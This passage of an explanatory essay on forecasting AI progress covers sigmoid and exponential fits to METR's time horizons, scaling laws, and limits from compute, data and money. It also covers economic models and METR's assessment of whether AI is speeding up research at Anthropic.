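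Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call the comparison unfair, note that their combined models have more adjustable numbers than METR's line, and say that the multiplication itself still needs testing. They consider continued exponential growth plausible, and their stated aim is to show how fragile the forecasts are. Even so, the version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, and its abstract still puts the midpoint in the past.

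### How a product of sigmoids behaves

To explain why staggered technologies could look like one exponential, Ge and colleagues proved a theorem about k sigmoids multiplied together, each with its midpoint a fixed time α after the one before:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the product's growth rate is the sum of the sigmoids' growth rates. A sigmoid grows like eˣ well before its midpoint, contributing a rate of 1, and is flat well after it, contributing nothing. The product's growth rate is therefore roughly the number of sigmoids that haven't levelled off yet.

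Before the first midpoint, that number is k, and f grows exponentially, like e^(kx). Between the first and last midpoints, f keeps growing, but its growth rate falls roughly as k − x/α. After the last midpoint, f has nearly stopped growing and is between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling itself.

Ge and colleagues call the middle phase exponential growth with a shrinking base. With five sigmoids two time units apart, the growth rate falls from about 4.9 at the start to 2.5 at the third midpoint and 0.6 at the last. On a noisy chart, part of this curve could look exponential. But its growth rate always falls, whereas METR's doubling times have become shorter since 2024.

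The theorem's curve bends the wrong way because the theorem assumes that every technology starts growing at the beginning. In the model that Ge and colleagues fitted to the data, reasoning has no effect until it arrives. If each new technique multiplies time horizons tenfold over two years and then stops, just as the next one starts, the result is close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale for as long as new techniques keep coming. We can't tell from the line that a technique is the last one until its gains stop.

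*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes how the air speed record rose through three or four generations of engine, including propellers and turbojets. Each generation improved until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it. The last stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor. Kurzweil described the same pattern in computing, except that he expected a successor every time.

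The staggered version survives the test that the single sigmoid failed, partly because its projection stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and flattens only afterwards. Both projections were too low before then. With a doubling time of seven months, o3's time horizon of two hours in April 2025 would have grown to about seven hours a year later, but METR put Mythos Preview's at 16 hours or more. By July, METR's tasks could no longer measure the strongest models reliably, so the same chart can't show whether the growth flattened.

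If a predicted plateau doesn't arrive, a believer in staggered S-curves can also explain that by adding a third technology, which makes the idea hard to refute and weak as a forecast. Ge and colleagues accept that the forecast depends on whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning is coming, which can't be determined from the time horizons alone.

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* suggests that people who know nothing about what drives a trend should expect it to last about as long as it already has. Counting from 2019, that gives the AI trend about another seven years, with a 22% chance that it ends in less than two (2 / (2 + 7)). But the result depends on the start date. If the relevant trend began with the first reasoning models in September 2024, it was about 20 months old when the essay appeared, and the same calculation gives a 55% chance that it ends within two years. The essay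 recommends forecasting from an understanding of the process instead, as with an epidemic, where the number of people still uninfected shows how far it can spread.

### Did growth speed up?

Epoch AI's study of April 2026 judged curves by how well they predicted data they had not seen, which is a fairer contest than the one in the table above. Its researchers compared eight curves, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. They used four measures of capability:

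- the ECI;
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon;
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks;
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning programs.

Because the horizons enter as logarithms, a straight line means exponential growth in hours, and a line that bends upwards means superexponential growth.

The researchers compared the curves using cross-validation. For the time horizons, they fitted each curve to the AI models released up to January 2024 and measured how far off its predictions were, mainly over the following six months. Then they added one more data point, fitted the curves again, and repeated this to the end of the data. They also checked whether leaving out a single AI model, or a block of days, would change which curve predicted best.

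On three of the four measures, a single straight line from 2023 onwards did worse than curves that allowed for a speed-up. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described the data best across those three measures. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast.

Epoch AI estimates that the leading models have gained 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. At five points per doubling, time horizons would double every 130 days instead of every ten months. The simplest reading is that growth switched from one exponential to a faster one. The study can't rule out true superexponential growth, because several continuously accelerating curves predicted almost as well. Newer results haven't settled the question, and Lee notes that the interval for Opus 4.6 is too wide to tell whether the latest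 apparent acceleration is real.

None of the eight curves has a ceiling, so the study doesn't test the staggered sigmoids. It shows that progress sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. Ge and colleagues also believe this, but they disagree with METR about what comes next.

WeirdML was the exception, since a single straight line fit its results best. On this benchmark, models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on working under such limits. It also has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change in the rate of progress.

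Epoch AI's warning about easily checked answers applies to all three measures that sped up, so the speedup may not extend far beyond programming and mathematics.

Many of the harder benchmarks added since 2024 require long chains of reasoning, which the new models are trained to produce. This could make a capability index rise faster even if broader ability kept improving at the same rate, and METR's longer tasks may have a similar effect on its time horizons. Because the two measures may share this bias, their agreement is weaker evidence of a general speed-up than agreement between independent measures would be.

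## What drives the growth, and can it be sustained?

A trend can change without warning, so forecasters have to look at what drives it. Developers can improve a model in five main ways: train it with more computation, find more efficient methods, collect more or better data, add reinforcement learning, or let the model compute for longer on each answer. Spending on computation has been growing three- to fourfold a year at the leading companies. That growth can't continue much beyond 2029, so further progress will depend increasingly on better methods.

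### Training compute and the scaling law

Developers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. In the AXRP podcast interview *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024), Sevilla, the head of Epoch AI, discusses its estimate that the compute used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. He couldn't think of any other sizeable part of the economy where an input grew that fast.

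According to the newest figures, in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

Much of that money doesn't go into bigger training runs. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed some of the company's internal figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the post. Outside estimates for GPT-4, released in 2023, are around 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Most of these much stronger models therefore needed less than five times GPT-4's compute, whereas growth of 4.5-fold a year would have meant about 90 times as much after three years.

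To see what extra compute buys, researchers look at pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of unseen text. A 2022 paper from Google DeepMind, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, described it with this scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss.
- E is the part that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable.
- N is the number of adjustable connections in the network, so A/N^α is the penalty for a network that is too small.
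- D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text, so B/D^β is the penalty for too little text.
- A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate by training many models of different sizes.

A bigger network shrinks only the A/N^α term, so with a fixed amount of text, the loss can never fall below E + B/D^β. Compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so a developer with ten times the compute does best to increase each by very roughly a factor of three.

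The part of the loss above E is called the reducible loss. If it is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, ten times the compute multiplies it by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. The table continues the calculation.

| Training compute | Reducible loss remaining | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 100% | |
| 10× | 89% | 11 points |
| 100× | 79% | 10 points |
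| 1,000× | 71% | 9 points |
| 10,000× | 63% | 8 points |
| 100,000× | 56% | 7 points |
| 1,000,000× | 50% | 6 points |

If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, each row represents about 18 months of growth, and halving the reducible loss takes about nine years. The exponent varies with the data and training method, but under any power law of this kind, steady exponential growth in compute gives smaller and smaller reductions in loss.

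### Small drops in loss, large gains in ability

Those reductions can still matter a lot, because the loss is an average over all tokens and most tokens are easy to predict, like the word after "once upon a". Suppose one token in a hundred, such as the result at the end of a calculation, depends on following an argument. A model that raises the probability it gives the right result from 10% to 90% has gained a valuable skill, but its average loss has fallen by only 0.022 (the natural logarithm of 9, divided by 100).

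Long tasks magnify small improvements further. An agent that makes a mistake in 1% of its steps has an even chance of getting through 69 steps without one. Halving the error rate raises that to 138 steps. This calculation is simplified, because real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, but it shows how task length could double without a dramatic change in the quality of each step.

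OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has put the relationship more boldly. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, an essay from Notes from the Circus, quotes him as writing that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources spent on it, and that each equal step in intelligence is worth far more than the last. The essay objects, much as critics of benchmark scores do, that nobody has shown such steps to be equal. The scaling law avoids this problem because it predicts loss rather than intelligence. But it doesn't predict which abilities will appear at which loss, and people have mostly found that out afterwards.

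### Better methods and better data

A more efficient method gets the same result from less compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure how much methods and data each contributed. They took a published training recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The newer data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and the newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they cut compute by a factor of about 44, or nearly a doubling of efficiency every year.

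Early training text came largely from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Later collections cover far more of the web, and their makers train a separate program to pick out the most useful pages.

These models were tiny by current standards, trained with no more than 10^19 FLOP. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which can train on a lot of mediocre text without harm. They also think better model designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, which small experiments can't measure.

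A public contest shows how fast training methods can improve on a fixed problem. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a set loss as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the time fell from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, through 82 improvements. But METR (2026) cautions that the model has only 124 million connections, and what works there may not matter in a model a thousand times larger.

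Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many innovations do little in small training runs and much more in large ones. Part of what looks like progress in methods therefore depends on growth in compute, and would slow if that growth slowed.

### OpenAI's loss record

Companies rarely publish their models' loss, but OpenAI did so in November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The company reports its models' log-perplexity, another name for the loss, on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training. The last column below converts this into the typical probability that a model assigns to the correct next token, assuming natural logarithms.

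| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began solving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% |
| An unreleased model | about 0.73 | 48% |

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Under the scaling law, steady growth in compute should make the curve flatten, so something else must have changed.

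OpenAI attributes the drop mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to AI automating the work. An anonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong (gw, 2026, *gw's Shortform*) says, less flatteringly, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated ideas and unused compute in a few months. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research.

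If the drop is mostly delayed progress, the average rate over the whole period is a better guide than the recent rate. From GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76, the loss fell by 0.23 in about four years, or roughly 0.06 a year, which is well over twice the earlier rate but far below the recent one. A few more models should settle the question, because the loss would fall more slowly once the backlog ran out.

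The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz relays a concern that a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, may have distorted the measurement. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so a new tokenizer can raise a model's loss even if the model is no worse. OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its chart may not correct for this. An uncorrected switch would hide some of the early progress and exaggerate the factor of seven, but it couldn't explain a drop in 2026 because it happened in 2024.

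The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the whole shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it's possible, since the sample of code is small. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same code with the same tokenizer, and it scored 0.819, close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One result from another company doesn't confirm the trend, but it reduces the chance that OpenAI's models do well only because the code is in OpenAI's programming style.

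A bigger limitation is that pretraining loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The figures below come from IT之家's report.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

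o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o at almost the same loss. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of that gain. GPT-4.5 was weaker than o3 despite clearly better pretraining.

In 2026 the mismatch went the other way, as the loss fell sharply without a matching jump in capability indices. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model could become much better at predicting the next token without improving as much at using a long stretch of reasoning, so a sevenfold speed-up in loss reduction does not necessarily mean a sevenfold speed-up in ability.

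### Does reinforcement learning give its boost only once?

When reasoning models arrived in late 2024, reinforcement learning used very little compute compared with pretraining. If it used 1% as much, a company could increase it a hundredfold and only double the total cost of training. Another tenfold increase would then multiply the total by more than five. Reinforcement learning can therefore grow relatively cheaply only until it catches up with pretraining, after which the overall training budget limits its growth.

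*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a LessWrong post, uses this to explain why METR's time horizons sped up. The post estimated that reinforcement learning had almost caught up with pretraining in xAI's Grok 4, and possibly in GPT-5, both from summer 2025. If the extra growth stopped there, it would bring the long-run trend forward by less than a year.

That hasn't happened so far. METR's rough estimates imply a doubling time of under four months from GPT-5 in August 2025 to Claude Mythos Preview the following April, which is still the faster pace. The catch-up argument could be right despite this, for two reasons. Reinforcement learning may have had more room to grow than the post assumed, because outsiders don't know how companies divide their compute. Better pretraining may also have taken over just as the boost from reinforcement learning faded, since OpenAI's loss began to fall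 sharply in February 2026.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, looked at each company separately in November 2026 and found that progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled in speed at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. Neither company sped up twice, so Anthropic may simply have adopted the same technique, reinforcement learning, later. The data are sparse, but if this is right, reinforcement learning causes a single change of pace. Progress at both companies continued at the faster pace, and it is unclear how long that will last.

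### Longer answers and their cost

Reasoning models also use more compute on every question, and Ord thinks this accounts for most of their advantage. *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the earlier model that probably served as its base. It plots the reasoning model's scores against the length of its answers to estimate what it would score with answers as short as the base model's. Any lead that remains at that length comes from better use of the same compute, and the rest of the lead comes from writing longer answers.

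| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the MATH questions, the longest answers were up to 30 times as long, and so cost up to 30 times as much. Scores rose linearly only when length grew exponentially. A company pays for training once and can spread that cost over all its users, but it pays for long answers every time. In *How well does RL scale*, Ord concludes that compute will drive less progress than many people expect, and that more of the progress it does drive will carry this recurring cost.

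The comparison covers one pair of models from one company, and Ord had to assume which base model it used. The comparison also can't show what happens from one generation of reasoning models to the next, which matters more for the future.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* replies that the cost per task may rise because AI is doing larger tasks. Suppose an AI does a task for $10 that would cost $100 in human wages. A year later, it does a task ten times as long for $100, while a person would cost $1,000. The cost per task has risen tenfold, but the AI still costs a tenth as much as the person. Such growth can continue without AI ever becoming uneconomic. Ord's worry applies when the AI's cost rises as a share of the human cost.

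Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was sustainable, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But its charts illustrate the idea with made-up data. A reader suggested that an easy test would be to check whether the cost of running AI on METR's tasks doubles faster than the time horizon does.

METR's "expenditure horizon" comes close to such a test for one research problem. This is the budget at which an AI and a person would achieve the same improvement; on smaller budgets, the AI achieves more. The Decoder reports that METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to improve on the NanoGPT training speed record, where people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gained. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gained 1% and 1.5%, and the highest expenditure horizon was $3,300. This problem was a hard case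 because people had already optimised it heavily. Still, extra spending stopped producing gains for the AIs while it continued to for people, as Redwood Research expects beyond a certain task size. The newer models got further before that happened.

### Falling prices for a fixed ability

While the most demanding tasks get more expensive, any given task gets cheaper very quickly. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a $100 task would cost about $7.70 after one year and 60 cents after two. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a much faster fall than the average.

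How fast the cost of AI falls depends heavily on the test and the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier Epoch AI finding of declines between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year. It also cites a study in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another. People can also increasingly run capable models at home. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card were at most a year behind the leading models.

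Falling prices considerably weaken the cost argument. If an AI costs ten times as much as a human to do a job, a 13-fold annual price decline makes it competitive in about eleven months. High running costs would then delay the use of new abilities by a year or two but not block it. This requires prices to keep falling, which depends on the same improvements in chips and methods that sustain the rest of the trend.

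### Power, chips, data and money

Single AI sites already use as much power as a power station produces. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* expected the first one-gigawatt campuses for a single AI company in 2026, such as OpenAI's in Abilene, Texas. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. If the computing power used in the largest training runs grows 4.5-fold a year and chips do twice as much work per watt every two years, the runs' power demand would grow about 3.2-fold a year. A run that fills a one-gigawatt site today would then need about 32 gigawatts in three years, roughly Great Britain's average electricity use. Companies can spread a run over several sites, but they can't build power stations fast enough to supply that much.

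Chip supply is growing more slowly than the biggest customers' spending. Epoch AI found that total compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold because newer chips also have better memory and faster connections to each other. With total capacity growing 2.6-fold a year, Anthropic can sustain fourfold growth only by taking a larger share of it each year, which it can't do indefinitely.

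The supply of text is also limited, because the internet isn't growing nearly as fast as training runs. Developers can train on the same text repeatedly, but after many repetitions this works less well than training on new text. They also train on text written by AI models. Patel and Han call it a crucial question how far this synthetic data can replace human text, but they did not test it. If it can't, the largest source of efficiency in their experiments will run out. Reinforcement learning needs less human text, but it requires tasks whose answers software can check.

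Money is probably the tightest limit. Anthropic is spending close to $40 billion a year on compute. If that quadrupled every year, it would reach $160 billion in 2027, $640 billion in 2028 and about $2.6 trillion in 2029, or around 2% of world output. A company could pay that only if AI had already taken over a large part of the economy.

Customers aren't yet increasing their spending at such a rate. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) reports figures from Ramp, a company that handles business expenses. Its clients' spending on AI tokens rose 42% in July 2026 but only 1.5% over the next two months and 1.65% in October, although prices were falling. Ramp's clients are only part of the market, and the slowdown may not last. According to the same article, OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in its latest quarter and has told investors that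 revenue will triple to $105 billion in 2027. Revenue would then grow as fast as its spending on compute, but the company already spends far more than it earns. If revenue falls short, OpenAI will have to borrow more, raise more from investors or expand its compute more slowly, which would also limit the gains from methods that help only in larger training runs.

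## Could AI speed up its own improvement?

AI already helps build the next AI, and at Anthropic this may have nearly doubled the pace of progress within a year. If each better model speeds up development of the next, progress could keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding chips and staff. A rough calculation from September 2026 suggests this feedback was still too weak to sustain such acceleration, though it was getting stronger.

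People call this recursive self-improvement, but they don't agree on what the term means. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses it to mean an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human help, a point the company says it has not reached. Others use it for any feedback in which better models speed up research. Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) avoid the term for this reason in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July note for METR. They ask whether the feedback is strong enough for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps getting faster while the number of researchers and the supply of compute stay the same.

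Even a fully automated laboratory could slow down if each improvement makes the next one much harder to find, so full automation wouldn't necessarily bring the intelligence explosion Good expected.

### A growth model of the loop

Whitfill and Cunningham's note introduces a longer paper with the same title, which they wrote with seven other economists. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

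growth rate of A = k · R^λ · A^(−β)

- A is algorithmic efficiency. When A doubles, developers need half as much compute to reach a given level of ability.
- R is research effort.
- λ sets how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the growth. If λ is ½, it gives only 1.4 times the growth.
- β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same effort produces half the growth after each doubling of A.
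- k is a constant that fixes the units.

When people do all the research, R depends on hiring, and growth fades unless the workforce keeps expanding. Economists have found this pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. If AI does the research instead, and R rises in proportion to A, the right-hand side becomes k · A^(λ−β). Growth then accelerates if λ is larger than β, is exactly exponential if they are equal, and fades if λ is smaller.

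The table shows one case of each kind, with the first doubling taking 12 months. The last column shows the accelerating case with a shortage of compute.

| Doubling of A | Accelerating (λ = 1, β = ½) | Fading (λ = ½, β = 1) | Accelerating until compute runs short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 8.5 | 17 | 8.5 |
| 3rd | 6 | 24 | 6 |
| 4th | 4.2 | 34 | 6 |
| 5th | 3 | 48 | 8.5 |
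| 6th | 2.1 | 68 | 12 |
| 7th | 1.5 | 96 | 17 |

In the accelerating case, each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 41 months, which makes the growth hyperbolic. In the fading case, each doubling takes 1.4 times as long as the one before, so although A never stops rising, the seventh doubling takes eight years.

### What a shortage of compute does

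AI research requires experiments, which need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into experiments and only about 10% into final training runs. Even a million AIs doing research around the clock would be of limited use if they had to wait for the same chips.

The last column shows the strictest version of this problem, where research effort equals AI labour or experimental compute, whichever is scarcer. There is only enough compute for three doublings. After that, R stays at eight times its starting value while ideas keep getting harder to find, so the doubling times lengthen again. For the first three doublings, this curve is indistinguishable from the one that runs to infinity.

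If the supply of compute keeps growing, progress continues, and its rate settles at λ/β times the growth rate of compute, which is twice as fast in this example. With experimental compute doubling every year, A would eventually double every six months. That is very fast, but it is ordinary exponential growth, and its rate depends on how quickly chip factories expand the supply of compute.

Real bottlenecks are probably softer, because a good researcher can get more out of each experiment. If compute is fixed and R rises only as A^s, where s is between 0 and 1, growth accelerates only if λ times s exceeds β. In the accelerating example, s must exceed ½. Nobody knows the real value of s. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how well research labour can replace compute, using 2014 to 2024 data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic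 and DeepSeek, but their results were inconclusive.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe "growth spurts", which happen when AI can improve only part of the process. If training a model takes two equally expensive steps and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper, the total cost falls by only about half. Some parts also have little room to improve. Software that already gets 50% of the possible work out of a chip can at most double that.

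### How strong is the loop now?

In a real laboratory, research effort rises in step with A only if a better algorithm produces a better model and that model makes research more productive. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the size of each effect.

One analysis assumes that algorithmic efficiency (A) and research inputs (R) have each been tripling every year. If growth is steady while both rise at the same rate, the extra research exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding improvements, so λ, which measures the effect of extra research, equals β, which measures the growing difficulty. The feedback loop of AI improving AI then sustains itself only if R rises at least as fast as A.

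A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For that gain to raise research effort by 1% too, each full ECI point has to raise research effort by about 15%. So if one version of Claude scores a point higher than the last, switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research as a whole about 15% more productive.

The evidence suggests that the actual gain per point is lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. In a survey that Anthropic published in April 2026, its staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have taken a more than ninefold gain, and Cunningham and colleagues think that even the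 fourfold figure is very likely too high.

This result is fragile. The paper lists another estimate, that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year. With that figure and the same growth in inputs, λ/β is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7% per point, so a 9% gain would be enough. But research inputs have probably grown faster than threefold recently, which raises the threshold again. The gain per point is also unlikely to stay constant, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration a first draft and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

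### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR has since seen much better data. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount and spending on agents, and they interviewed about 15 key employees. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November.

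The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Mowshowitz quotes METR's overall judgement that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

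Outsiders can't see part of this speed-up. Anthropic published an estimate of 1.7 with its model Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three of these models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

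METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. Its researchers attribute perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, but stress that this number is uncertain. On the simplest reading, Anthropic's pace is now 1.9 times what it was, and without AI's help it would be roughly 1.2 times.

AI contributes mostly as an assistant. Staff told METR that models don't yet drive the research on their own, though there are signs that autonomous work will soon matter more. Forecasts of when AI will fully automate the research vary widely. The writer Benjamin Todd, cited by Mowshowitz, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that AI could do nearly all of it by the end of 2027. Kwa used a simple model, published in February 2026 and listed in METR's *Notes*, to predict 99% automation in about 2032.

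METR looked for bottlenecks that would slow AI progress and found no sign that algorithms, data, training compute or experimental compute would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information, and it isn't confident in its current view. A year is also too short to show the effect of limits on money and chips, which become severe only towards 2029.

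Outsiders can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* says the redactions include how much progress came from compute, data and algorithms, as well as the analysis of several bottlenecks. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but found it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work.

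The 1.9 deserves more trust than the 80% because it comes from test scores and has a confidence interval. The 80% is a judgement based on evidence the public can't see, and METR reports that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to fit that evidence together.

### More money, more staff and a slow start

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano suggest instead that more spending and other inputs explain much of the speed-up. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because a company can also spend more on experiments, data and people. Xataka mentions extra hiring as a possible cause. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025, and warns that it may have given them too little weight.

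Claude Mythos Preview was a large jump in ability, but AI speeding up its own improvement may not explain it. Anthropic interviewed the people who made the key advances and reported that they had done so without significant help from AI. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, which quotes this statement, suggests that a larger training run was another likely factor. Anthropic admits that it can't publish the details that would support its account.

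Anthropic had more money to spend. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that its revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold at OpenAI. But spending is partly a feedback loop too, because better models bring in customers, whose payments buy the compute for the next model. Cunningham and colleagues include such loops in a fuller version of their model and expect the larger ones to work more slowly. If Imas and Garicano are right, AI may still be speeding up its own improvement, but by bringing in money rather than by helping with research. How much it can do so depends on how much customers and investors will pay.

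Anthropic may also have been catching up. METR acknowledges that its growth between 2023 and 2025 could have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. This fits nostalgebraist's finding that OpenAI sped up in 2024 and Anthropic only in late 2025. If a normal pace for those years was 25% higher than Anthropic's, the speed-up shrinks from a factor of 1.9 to about 1.5, which is still considerable but leaves much less for AI to explain.

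A single doubling of the pace is not a self-sustaining acceleration, even if AI caused all of it. In the growth model with λ at 1, doubling R immediately doubles the growth rate, but growth then fades as ideas get harder to find, unless the next models raise R again. We can test for self-sustaining acceleration by checking whether a second speed-up follows the first without a matching rise in spending. METR saw evidence that some growth rates had recently risen further, but the public can't tell which ones or by how much.

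### Why activity is not progress

AI companies' most striking figures are about how much work AI does. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. In September, it reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In informal Slack polls, its staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate from a few months before.

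None of these numbers measures how much better the next model is. An agent can spend a day on an experiment nobody needed, or write 500 lines of code where 50 would do. METR considered the Slack polls very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and individual gains don't add up to an equal gain for the company.

A large speed-up in one activity also produces a smaller speed-up in overall progress. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI speeds up engineering work 1.6-fold but overall AI progress only 1.15- to 1.2-fold. Engineering is only part of the labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms are only part of progress. For example, if each share is 70%, engineering has a combined weight of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34, and the overall speed-up is 1.6 to the power 0.34, or about 1.17-fold.

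The same arithmetic can make the code figures look more impressive. If coding has a weight of one third in a researcher's output, eight times as much code doubles that output, since the cube root of 8 is 2. Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, used standard economic models and estimated that coding agents alone more than double output. The estimate assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

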